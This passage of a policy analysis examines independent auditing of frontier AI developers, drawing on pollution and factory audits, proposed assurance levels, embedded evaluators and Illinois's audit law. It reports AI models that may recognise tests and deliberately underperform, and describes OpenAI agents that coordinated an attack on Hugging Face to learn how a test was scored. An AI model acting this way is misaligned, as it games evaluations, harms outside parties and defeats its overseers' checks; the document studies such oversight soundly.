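The experiment compared the old system with the whole package, so it can't show how much random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee or the backchecks achieved individually. Duflo and colleagues thought they had too few plants to test each part separately. They do offer weaker evidence on two parts:

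- When the accuracy bonuses began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at treatment plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. The timing suggests that the bonuses improved accuracy, but something else could have changed at the same time.
- Auditors at plants under the old system reported more accurately if they had recently been through a backcheck. They may have realized that someone could check those plants too.

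The researchers also explain why the parts might not work alone. If nobody checks, an assigned auditor who receives a fixed fee can still skip the measurements or take a bribe. Backchecks provide only a weak incentive if plants can still reward lenient auditors by rehiring them. Random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the work.

The results cover only two years, and Duflo and colleagues caution that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors. They estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but describe these figures as far from definitive.

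Gujarat adopted much of the reform in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and plants pay a fixed price. The new guidelines also require a second check of auditors' work, according to J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. 3ie, which helped fund the study, confirms the random assignment and predetermined fee in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. J-PAL gives no figures for how accurate audits have been under the statewide scheme.

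### Audits of overseas factories

Clothing and electronics brands often hire firms to check whether their suppliers' factories follow rules on wages, working hours, child labor and safety. Short, Toffel and Hugill's *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* examines 16,795 such audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. It compares audits of the same factory over time and accounts for how many audits the factory had already had. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

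| Feature of the audit | Difference in recorded violations |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| A member of the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team's best-trained member had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| The team was all women, compared with all men | 6% more |
| The team had both men and women, compared with all men | 7% more |

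A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses would find about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. A graduate degree made no significant difference. Teams with longer-serving members also recorded more violations, but each extra year of service added fewer.

The effect of who paid looks small next to the false reporting in Gujarat, although the two studies measured different things. The factories had less power over their auditors than the Gujarat plants did, because the audits were for brands, which nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. The 8% difference may therefore be closer to the effect of paying an auditor without choosing one. That would suggest that a law letting a developer pay its auditor but not choose it would remove much of the problem.

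This evidence is less direct than the Gujarat results because nobody went back to the factories to count the real violations. Brands might also have decided whether factories paid for audits based on factors that affected the results, although the auditing company's staff said they did not. The company's managers assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so the findings on training and repeat visits are less likely to reflect deliberate matching of auditors to factories.

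### Whether reputation keeps auditors honest

An auditor known for false reports might lose the trust of regulators and investors, and then its clients. If that threat were strong enough, companies could safely keep choosing their auditors. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) looked for this effect among 17 audit firms that plants in the Gujarat experiment had hired under the old system.

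Some of the evidence supports the reputation argument. The firms differed widely in accuracy, and a firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy received about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. Plants that hired the more accurate firm also had 22% fewer costly penalties, such as orders to close. The head of the regulator said it knew which auditors were good and which were bad. The researchers think relatively clean plants paid for a trustworthy auditor to show the regulator that they had little to hide.

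But 15 of the 17 audit firms reported less pollution on average than the backchecks found, and the gap was statistically significant for seven of them. Reputation allowed a few accurate auditors to stay in business, but it didn't drive out the others, because dirtier plants still wanted lenient reports.

The AI audit market will probably be much more concentrated than Gujarat's, and a large firm with many clients has more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentration can improve auditors' incentives, but they think recent US history shows it isn't enough without oversight. They cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

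Reputation also works only if people can find out when a report was wrong. Pollution can be measured again within days, but a developer's weak safeguards might cause no visible harm for years. If the state keeps audit results confidential, as the July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have done, the public cannot compare auditors either. A regulator could help by publishing how often each auditor's findings failed a second check, much as port inspection schemes rank the organizations that certify ships.

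### Remedies and their costs

Each of the main remedies changes a different part of the auditor's calculation.

| Remedy | How it helps | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator assigns the auditor | The client can't dismiss a strict auditor | The auditor may lack the right expertise, and the regulator must track conflicts |
| Clients pay a fixed fee into a pool | Pay doesn't depend on the result | A fee set too low encourages skipped work, and one set too high wastes money |
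| Someone else repeats part of the audit | False reports are more likely to come to light | The client pays for some work twice and shares secrets with more people |
| Auditors rotate | They have less future income to protect and less time to become friendly with the client | Each new auditor has to learn how the company works |
| Auditors can't sell the client other services, and staff must wait before changing sides | The client has fewer ways to reward leniency | Fewer experts qualify |
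| Auditors are liable for bad work | A false report becomes more expensive | Insurance raises fees, and good firms may avoid risky clients |
| Auditors disclose their financial ties | Outsiders can discount a doubtful report | The conflict remains |

Gujarat's old rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at one plant, but false reporting was still widespread. Rotation seems to do little by itself if the departing auditor wants to work for similar clients. Short and colleagues recommend rotating the individuals on the team, which preserves some of the firm's knowledge of the client. Managers of auditing firms told them that sending the same people back made audits quicker and cheaper, so even rotating individuals would raise costs. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year, so that the auditor doesn't have to start from scratch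 each time.

Brundage and colleagues recommend several of these remedies for frontier AI. They want auditors to disclose financial relationships. They also want standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for favorable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Illinois and California have written conflict-of-interest rules for AI auditors.

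Brundage and colleagues are more cautious about payment. They report that philanthropy and developers' payments currently fund most AI assessment organizations, and they list alternatives: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, an industry-wide levy, or a mixture. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention because both have more reason than developers to want an accurate account of the risks. But they find little evidence on how well the alternatives work, and they recommend research instead of a particular model.

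Each alternative payer has its own interests. An insurer wants to know about losses that its policy covers, but a catastrophe could cost far more than the policy limit. Business customers care most about failures that would affect their own operations. An industry body funded by a levy on developers might let them influence which auditors it hires. A regulator's pool avoids these problems, but it requires a regulator with enough expertise and independence to run it.

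### Random assignment with five developers and six auditors

Random assignment suited Gujarat because it had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, and no single plant mattered much to a firm. Frontier AI has only a few large developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialized organizations able to assess them employ only a few hundred people on this work, including government staff. METR, one of the best-known private evaluators, has 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which focuses on deception by AI models, has about 15 to 20.

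Independent auditors can be hard to find. In a hypothetical market with five developers and six auditors, each auditor already sells consulting, security testing or model evaluation to three of the developers, and can audit only one a year.

| Developer | Auditors that have no contract with it |
|---|---|
| A | 6 |
| B | 5 and 6 |
| C | 1, 4 and 5 |
| D | 2, 3 and 4 |
| E | 1, 2 and 3 |

If the regulator ignores these contracts when it assigns each developer a different auditor, there are 720 possible assignments, and on average three of the five developers would receive an auditor that already earns money from them. These developers couldn't dismiss the auditor from the audit, but they could cancel its other contracts after a bad report.

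If the regulator excludes these conflicts, only eight of the 720 assignments remain. Developer A gets Auditor 6 in all of them, which leaves only Auditor 5 for Developer B. The draw is random only for the other three developers. A rule against using the same auditor two years in a row would leave Developer A with no eligible auditor in the second year.

Excluding auditors with conflicts of interest also gives developers a way to avoid a strict auditor. If Developer A expects Auditor 6 to be strict, it can offer Auditor 6 a small consulting contract. Auditor 6 then has a conflict, and no eligible auditor remains. The regulator could partly prevent this by counting only contracts signed before a fixed date, but it would then have to allow an auditor that started working for the developer after that date.

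A stricter rule would make firms choose between auditing developers and selling them other services. Suppose four of the six firms choose auditing and end their other contracts. After a cooling-off period, the regulator could assign any of them to any developer and rotate the assignments, although one firm would need enough staff for two audits. If the legislature set the first audits several years ahead, the cooling-off period could pass before they began.

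This would be expensive. The four firms would lose their other income from developers, and the developers would lose four of their outside evaluators. If each developer paid $2 million a year into a pool, each firm would receive an average of $2.5 million, enough to employ ten people at $250,000 each. That may be too few for an audit that covers biology, cybersecurity and corporate governance. Developers could probably afford a higher fee, since $2 million is 0.4% of $500 million, the revenue at which California's fullest duties begin.

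Even then, auditors might be lenient with a developer in the hope of working for it later, because each developer represents a fifth of the market. A cooling-off period after the last audit would reduce this temptation, but it could also discourage experts from becoming auditors. The regulator would also have to guarantee auditors access to models, because otherwise a developer could still punish a strict firm by obstructing its next audit.

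Second checks could be more thorough than in Gujarat because there would be so few audits. Repeating one in five would mean only one a year, so the regulator would learn little about most of the auditors. The regulator could instead have a government institute or university repeat part of every audit. The regulator would have to choose the parts carefully, because two competent auditors may disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. They should agree on whether the developer ran a promised test before release, so a mistake about that would be harder to excuse.

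## What an AI auditor must see and how long a finding lasts

Even an auditor that a regulator assigns and pays can't conclude more than the evidence supports. A port inspector can board a ship and ask the crew to start the emergency generator, but most of the evidence about a frontier AI model is on the developer's computers, and an outsider may not know what to ask for.

### The evidence an auditor needs

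Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a company correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might find that a public chatbot has strong safeguards, while the developer's staff use a more capable model with weaker ones. To avoid such errors, someone auditing a frontier AI framework needs several kinds of evidence:

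- Models and safeguards. The auditor needs the version that customers use, to see how well the safeguards work, and a version without safeguards, to see what the model could do if someone got around them. A model that refuses to answer a dangerous question may still know the answer.
- Training and evaluation records. To check a developer's test results, the auditor needs the test questions, the scoring rules and logs of the model's answers, as well as the final score.
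- Security arrangements. A developer can protect its public service well and still leave its model weights exposed. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the developer's safeguards.
- Internal deployment. Developers keep early versions, research models and special versions for particular customers. An outsider who tests only public products will not find these.
- Board and staff evidence. Minutes, release checklists and approval emails show who decided to release a model and what they knew. Interviews help the auditor find out whether staff follow the written procedure, which the records alone may not show, as with seafarers' hours of rest.

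Records of computing use can also reveal a model that the developer has not mentioned. Suppose a developer's data centers did 100 units of computation in a year, but the models and services it disclosed account for only 70. The auditor would have to ask what the other 30 were for. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting. They consider it technically hard, and expect auditors doing less thorough work to take the developer's figures on trust.

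Developers have good reasons to restrict this access, since a leak could help competitors or criminals. An auditor could work on the developer's premises or on a secured laptop, and different members of the team could see different secrets. The auditor also needs to keep its tests private, because a developer that watches them could prepare its next model for them. Brundage and colleagues report that researchers have tried software that keeps both sides' information private, but only on small systems not in commercial use. They also want an AI auditor, like a financial auditor, to draw a negative conclusion if a developer refuses access without a good reason.

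Illinois's audit law has an access clause, but most outside reviewers have had to negotiate access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. The assessment covered one month. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it could use a version without safeguards and received answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

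### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can report the same finding based on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The level describes the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the developer, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor has to assume | Example of a conclusion |
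|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months. Remote access to several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off, and a limited set of documents | The developer's statements are true | In a three-week test, the auditor found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | At least several months. More technical access, samples of training and testing logs, safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | The samples are representative, and the developer is not actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor got the same test results as the developer and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for this model |
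| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years. Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system, process or decision | The monitoring equipment works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The developer has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous. Several independent teams, unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records | Nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks | The developer has kept to an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

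Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI because auditors can already do it. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that it costs $300,000 to $600,000. An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and obvious gaps in the developer's documents, but mostly relies on the developer's own account of what happens inside the company. This makes AAL-1 a weak basis for a compliance audit.

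AAL-2 is the lowest level at which the auditor systematically compares policy with practice. An AAL-2 audit can expose carelessness, selective reporting of good test results, and procedures that staff don't follow. It costs an estimated $1 million or more. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might be, for example, companies whose models have recently been within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 audits to become possible by mid-year if developers and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect secrets.

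#### Why the higher levels are not yet feasible

An AAL-3 or AAL-4 auditor has to establish that nothing important is missing from the material the developer hands over, which is much harder than checking the material itself because small acts can have large consequences. An employee could carry model weights out of a data center on a USB stick, or switch off a safeguard in seconds. Brundage and colleagues suggest better compute accounting and rewards for whistleblowers, but don't think existing methods can rule out enough of these possibilities.

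The higher levels also require auditors to see much more secret material, and to keep monitoring the developer after the first examination. One possible solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a developer prove a statement about its system without revealing anything else. A developer might use one to prove that it is still running the audited model. These proofs currently take too much computing power for practical use on frontier models. Another option is a device that sends a small, pre-agreed signal out of a data center but can't carry commands back in.

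Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They called both dates uncertain. AAL-3 would also require someone other than the developer to pay the auditor.

#### Tests that the model recognizes

All four levels depend partly on tests of the model, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it does in ordinary use. It might follow rules it would otherwise break, or deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability. This possibility makes a reassuring result weaker evidence that the model is safe. An AAL-2 auditor would look for such behavior by examining the model's internal workings, but could not be sure of finding it.

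Test results can also mislead when the model is not hiding anything. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results are hard to apply outside the settings tested. The problem grows as developers connect models to tools and to each other, because each connection adds ways for the outcome to vary.

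### One commitment under three kinds of review

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model that reaches "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity. A model reaches the "High" threshold in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

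Suppose OpenAI tests a new model, decides it has High capability, adds classifiers that block dangerous requests, and releases it. Classifiers are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

#### A planner's signature

A reviewer modeled on a Massachusetts TUR planner would check that the framework defines the threshold, explains how OpenAI tests for it, describes the safeguards and covers the other subjects that the law requires. If the law also copied the Massachusetts standard of "good faith and reasonable effort", she could ask what alternatives OpenAI had considered and refuse to sign if it had ignored an obvious one.

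Her signature would cover only the plan, not whether OpenAI had tested this model or turned on the classifiers. She would also have difficulty applying the words "sufficiently minimize", because the commitment gives no figure for how much risk may remain. A Massachusetts planner can compare a payback period with the plant's own three-year limit.

#### A ship-style audit

An auditor modeled on ISM Code auditors would visit OpenAI and follow the procedure from beginning to end. He would compare the date of the cybersecurity test with the release date, find out who approved the safeguards, and interview the people involved. He might also ask staff to show him that they could tighten the classifiers in an emergency. If OpenAI had released the model before finishing the test, he would record a non-conformity.

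This audit would show whether OpenAI followed its procedure, at least in the cases the auditor examined. He could still pass a release that relied on a poor test, or confirm that the classifiers were on without finding out that users could easily get around them.

For a different threshold, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report considered the risks of AI automating research and development, relying partly on a survey of how people used its models. METR (2026) reviewed that section and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticized the survey's sample size and question wording, and thought the argument overlooked some ways in which AI could speed up research. An auditor who checked only that Anthropic had done the survey and filed the report could have missed these problems. METR's finding doesn't show that Anthropic's conclusion was wrong.

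#### An AAL-2 audit

An AAL-2 auditor would do much of the ship-style auditor's work and also examine the model. The auditor would repeat some of OpenAI's tests on a version without classifiers, then try to get dangerous help from the version customers use. The auditor would also check that the released model was the one OpenAI had tested. With this evidence, the auditor could report that OpenAI had followed its release procedure and describe any requests that got past the classifiers.

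The audit would still depend on samples. Suppose OpenAI ran 40 tests and misreported two of them. If the auditor repeated eight tests chosen at random, the chance of missing both bad results would be

(32/40) × (31/39) ≈ 64%.

Repeating 20 tests would reduce the chance to about 24% but take more time and money. The auditor could improve the odds by concentrating on the tests that mattered most to the release decision.

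An AAL-2 auditor could also miss a model that OpenAI had not released. A successful audit could provide much better evidence about the remaining risk, but people could still disagree about whether that risk was acceptable, and someone would have to decide what "sufficiently" means.

### When a finding expires

A ship's safety certificate can last five years with checks in between, and California's abandoned audit clauses called for one audit a year. Frontier models can change much faster. Anthropic had at least two frontier models in the first months of 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so its findings don't apply to Mythos Preview. If a yearly audit had examined Opus 4.6 in February, Mythos Preview would not have been audited until the following February.

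If a developer releases a new model every three months, a yearly audit would examine only one model in four. A thorough audit can also take so long that the developer has a better model by the time the auditor reports. But a complete AAL-2 audit of every release would cost an estimated minimum of $4 million a year, and the auditor would probably start each audit before finishing the last.

Brundage and colleagues propose to check different things at different intervals:

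- Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year.
- A new model, a major training run or a serious incident would trigger a review of the decisions and safeguards that it affected.
- Software would continuously watch for fast changes, such as a change in the model's settings or its behavior.

Each finding would also state the conditions under which it holds. In the OpenAI example, the auditor might limit the finding to one version of the model, used through the public service, with the classifiers at a stated setting. If OpenAI loosened the classifiers or offered the model to some customers without them, the finding would lapse for that use until the auditor reviewed the change. Each finding would also have an expiry date, in case nobody noticed a relevant change.

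Deciding which changes to a model should reopen an audit is difficult. Developers may adjust a model every few days, and an auditor who reopened the audit each time would never finish. If only large changes reopened it, a developer could make many small ones that together had the same effect. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed threshold.

Documents can also change during a review. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, dated February 11, and then a revised version on March 3. METR reviewed each version separately (METR, 2026). It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match, and promised a further review if any other changes materially affected its opinions. If reviews aren't tied to specific versions, a developer could publish a favorable review beside a report that the reviewer never read.

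### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. This led to an event-triggered review, in which OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate the agents' behavior. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigated, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on August 26, about six weeks after the attack.

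The reviewers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they raised concerns about gaps, OpenAI provided a broader set, and they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in total. To test whether this set was complete, they took 100 random messages that the agents had sent one another and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. A two-day review would have depended on a much smaller sample that OpenAI had chosen.

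The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too. The transcripts were so long that the team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. The agents doing the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled the team.

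With this access, METR could conclude that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. It thought their main motive was to learn how the test was scored. The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions about the agents and the test. It excluded questions about how training had produced the agents' behavior, whether that behavior was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, and whether its planned fixes would work. The report therefore describes in detail what the agents did, but it is not an audit of OpenAI's compliance with its framework.

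OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR could state whether the removals mattered, and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its editing decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

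METR thinks a full investigation needs more access than it had in this case. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behavior, and search training data for similar incidents. Investigators could then examine both what the agents did and why.

### Embedded evaluators

Auditors already working inside a company could observe decisions as people made them, while an outside team that arrives after an incident has to reconstruct events. Brundage and colleagues suggest embedding auditors as a low-technology way to monitor a developer continuously, and point out that US regulators do something similar at large banks and nuclear plants.

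On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this idea, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The September pledges are voluntary, though some federal bills also deal with embedded evaluators.

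#### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But in early October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators published, two unnamed people told Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators could reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors.

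Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. Anthropic kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports. Redaction and approval can be hard to separate, because the details a company considers secret may be the ones a reader needs to judge the risk.

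Evaluators also depend on staff who feel free to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

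#### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess.

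On October 15 Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The team can't see customer data or legally privileged material, and generally can't see details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

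METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can tell the public if it thinks a redaction goes too far. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier can also publish without permission but receive less information. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

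This arrangement gives METR a much better chance of noticing a gap between policy and practice than a short pre-release test would. It has some features of an AAL-3 audit, such as broad access inside the company. But an AAL-3 auditor would have authority to examine any system and enough computing records to detect a hidden training run. Anthropic can also end the arrangement because it is voluntary, while it could not dismiss an auditor that a regulator had assigned.

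#### What OpenAI has done

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
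- Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's tests of model behavior. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A similar rule about employee conversations could keep some of the most useful evidence out of the public report when an auditor is checking whether staff follow a written procedure.

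thezvi welcomes the agreements and considers the four organizations credible, but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. He also points out that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If OpenAI released a High-capability model before its safeguards were ready, none of these evaluators would have the job of finding out.

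## Audit duties adopted or proposed since SB 53

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an auditor who checks whether they follow their own frameworks. The requirement comes from the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls the audit duty a first for a US state AI law. New York chose to use a state office instead of hired auditors. A bill in Congress would add a more demanding review for the largest developers. Six technology companies have also promised the White House that they will hire auditors voluntarily.

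### The Illinois audit duty

The Illinois Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on May 21, 2026, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Legislators took most of the text from California's SB 53. The two share definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer, and both require a framework to cover the same ten subjects. The audit requirement has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

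Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enrolled, requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty to have a framework also starts on January 1, 2028, while the whistleblower rules and a duty to file a disclosure statement start a year earlier. An auditor who began work in January 2028 would therefore find almost no record of compliance with the Illinois framework duty. The audit clause also sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or later.

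#### What the auditor examines

The audit covers compliance with Section 10, which requires developers to write, follow, publish and update a framework, publish transparency reports, send the state summaries of risk from internal use, and avoid materially false statements. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) summarizes the audit as covering compliance with the act's obligations, but the deadlines for reporting safety incidents are in Section 15 and the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. An auditor would have to check those subjects only where the developer has made promises about them in its own framework.

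The auditor must write a report that contains:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and any recommendations for improving compliance;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has appointed senior staff to implement them and given those staff enough power;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages such conflicts;
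- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to finish its biological weapons tests before every release and to let the head of safety delay a launch. The auditor finds that the developer finished the tests in time for four releases out of five, and that the head of safety has never delayed a launch without first asking the head of sales. She would report the late test if she considered it material, and criticize the head of safety's weak position as a failure of internal control. She would also have to decide whether four out of five amounts to substantial compliance, which the act doesn't define.

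#### Compliance or adequacy

The auditor in this example would not have to consider whether the biological weapons test was adequate. Section 10 requires a developer to describe its thresholds and mitigations, and to follow its description, but sets no minimum for either. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, said in WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* that an independent auditor would check whether AI companies "in fact adhere to their safety commitments".

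Two parts of the clause go somewhat further. To assess internal controls, the auditor has to judge the quality of the company's governance, specifically whether it makes compliance likely. The auditor also has to check the developer's statements about catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk, because Section 10 prohibits materially false or misleading ones. If a developer announced that its safeguards made a dangerous model safe to release, an auditor could hardly check the statement without considering how well the safeguards work. The prohibition exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an auditor would probably use it only against claims with very little support.

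California's July 2025 draft would have required the auditor to report any part of the protocol too vague to audit. Illinois did not adopt this requirement. An Illinois auditor could still mention vague wording, but a vague framework would make a developer's material deviations harder to catch.

#### Auditing standards that don't exist yet

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In US accounting, the first four words refer specifically to standards that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants issues for auditing financial statements. Frontier AI has no equivalent, so a court would have to decide what the phrase means for an audit of, say, a company's tests for dangerous hacking ability.

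Auditors might have to follow the general principles of financial auditing, such as planning the work, gathering enough evidence and documenting how they reached their conclusions. Accountants also have standards for examining whether a company complied with a law. These would rule out simply accepting the developer's word, but they would not specify how many safety tests an auditor must repeat or whether she needs a version of the model without safeguards.

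The phrase could also refer to whatever AI auditors come to do in practice. The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose could become that practice, but an auditor could defend much lighter work in the meantime. If a developer ran 40 tests before a release, one auditor might confirm that the results all predate it, while another might repeat 20 of the tests. Each could claim to follow best practice, because no recognized body has chosen between the two approaches.

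The act doesn't give any state agency the job of writing auditing standards. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security must publish a yearly report from 2029, but in it the agency can only recommend changes to the law. Audit reports must describe the methods used, which provides some protection because readers will be able to see which auditors repeated the tests.

#### Who can be an auditor

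The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Read literally, this requires a firm to have worked with such experts before, but not to assign one to the audit. There is no license, and no official has to approve the choice. The developer decides whether a firm is competent, though the attorney general can later challenge the decision.

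A developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest." The term clearly covers an auditor that owns shares in the developer, and it might cover one that earns most of its income from selling security tests to the developer. The broader reading could rule out many of the firms with relevant expertise, because they already have contracts with developers.

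The clause lets the developer pay the auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year, which was the main threat to honest auditing in Gujarat. The clause contains no rotation rule, assigned auditor or second check. It also sets no penalty for an auditor who reports falsely, although other laws on fraud or professional negligence might apply. California's abandoned draft included a small penalty for false reporting.

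#### Access to the developer's material

The auditor is entitled to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. METR had no such legal right in its investigation at OpenAI. The clause does not list staff, computer systems or models. An auditor would have a good argument that she can't check a framework without interviewing staff or testing a model, but a developer could reply that neither staff nor models are "materials".

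The developer can protect its secrets by requiring the auditor to work on its premises and restricting her from taking notes or copying, keeping or removing documents. The act doesn't require these restrictions to be reasonable. They could make a bad audit hard to detect, because an auditor who keeps no copies of the evidence cannot later show a regulator how she reached her conclusion. A second auditor would have to ask the developer for the same documents.

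#### Publication and penalties

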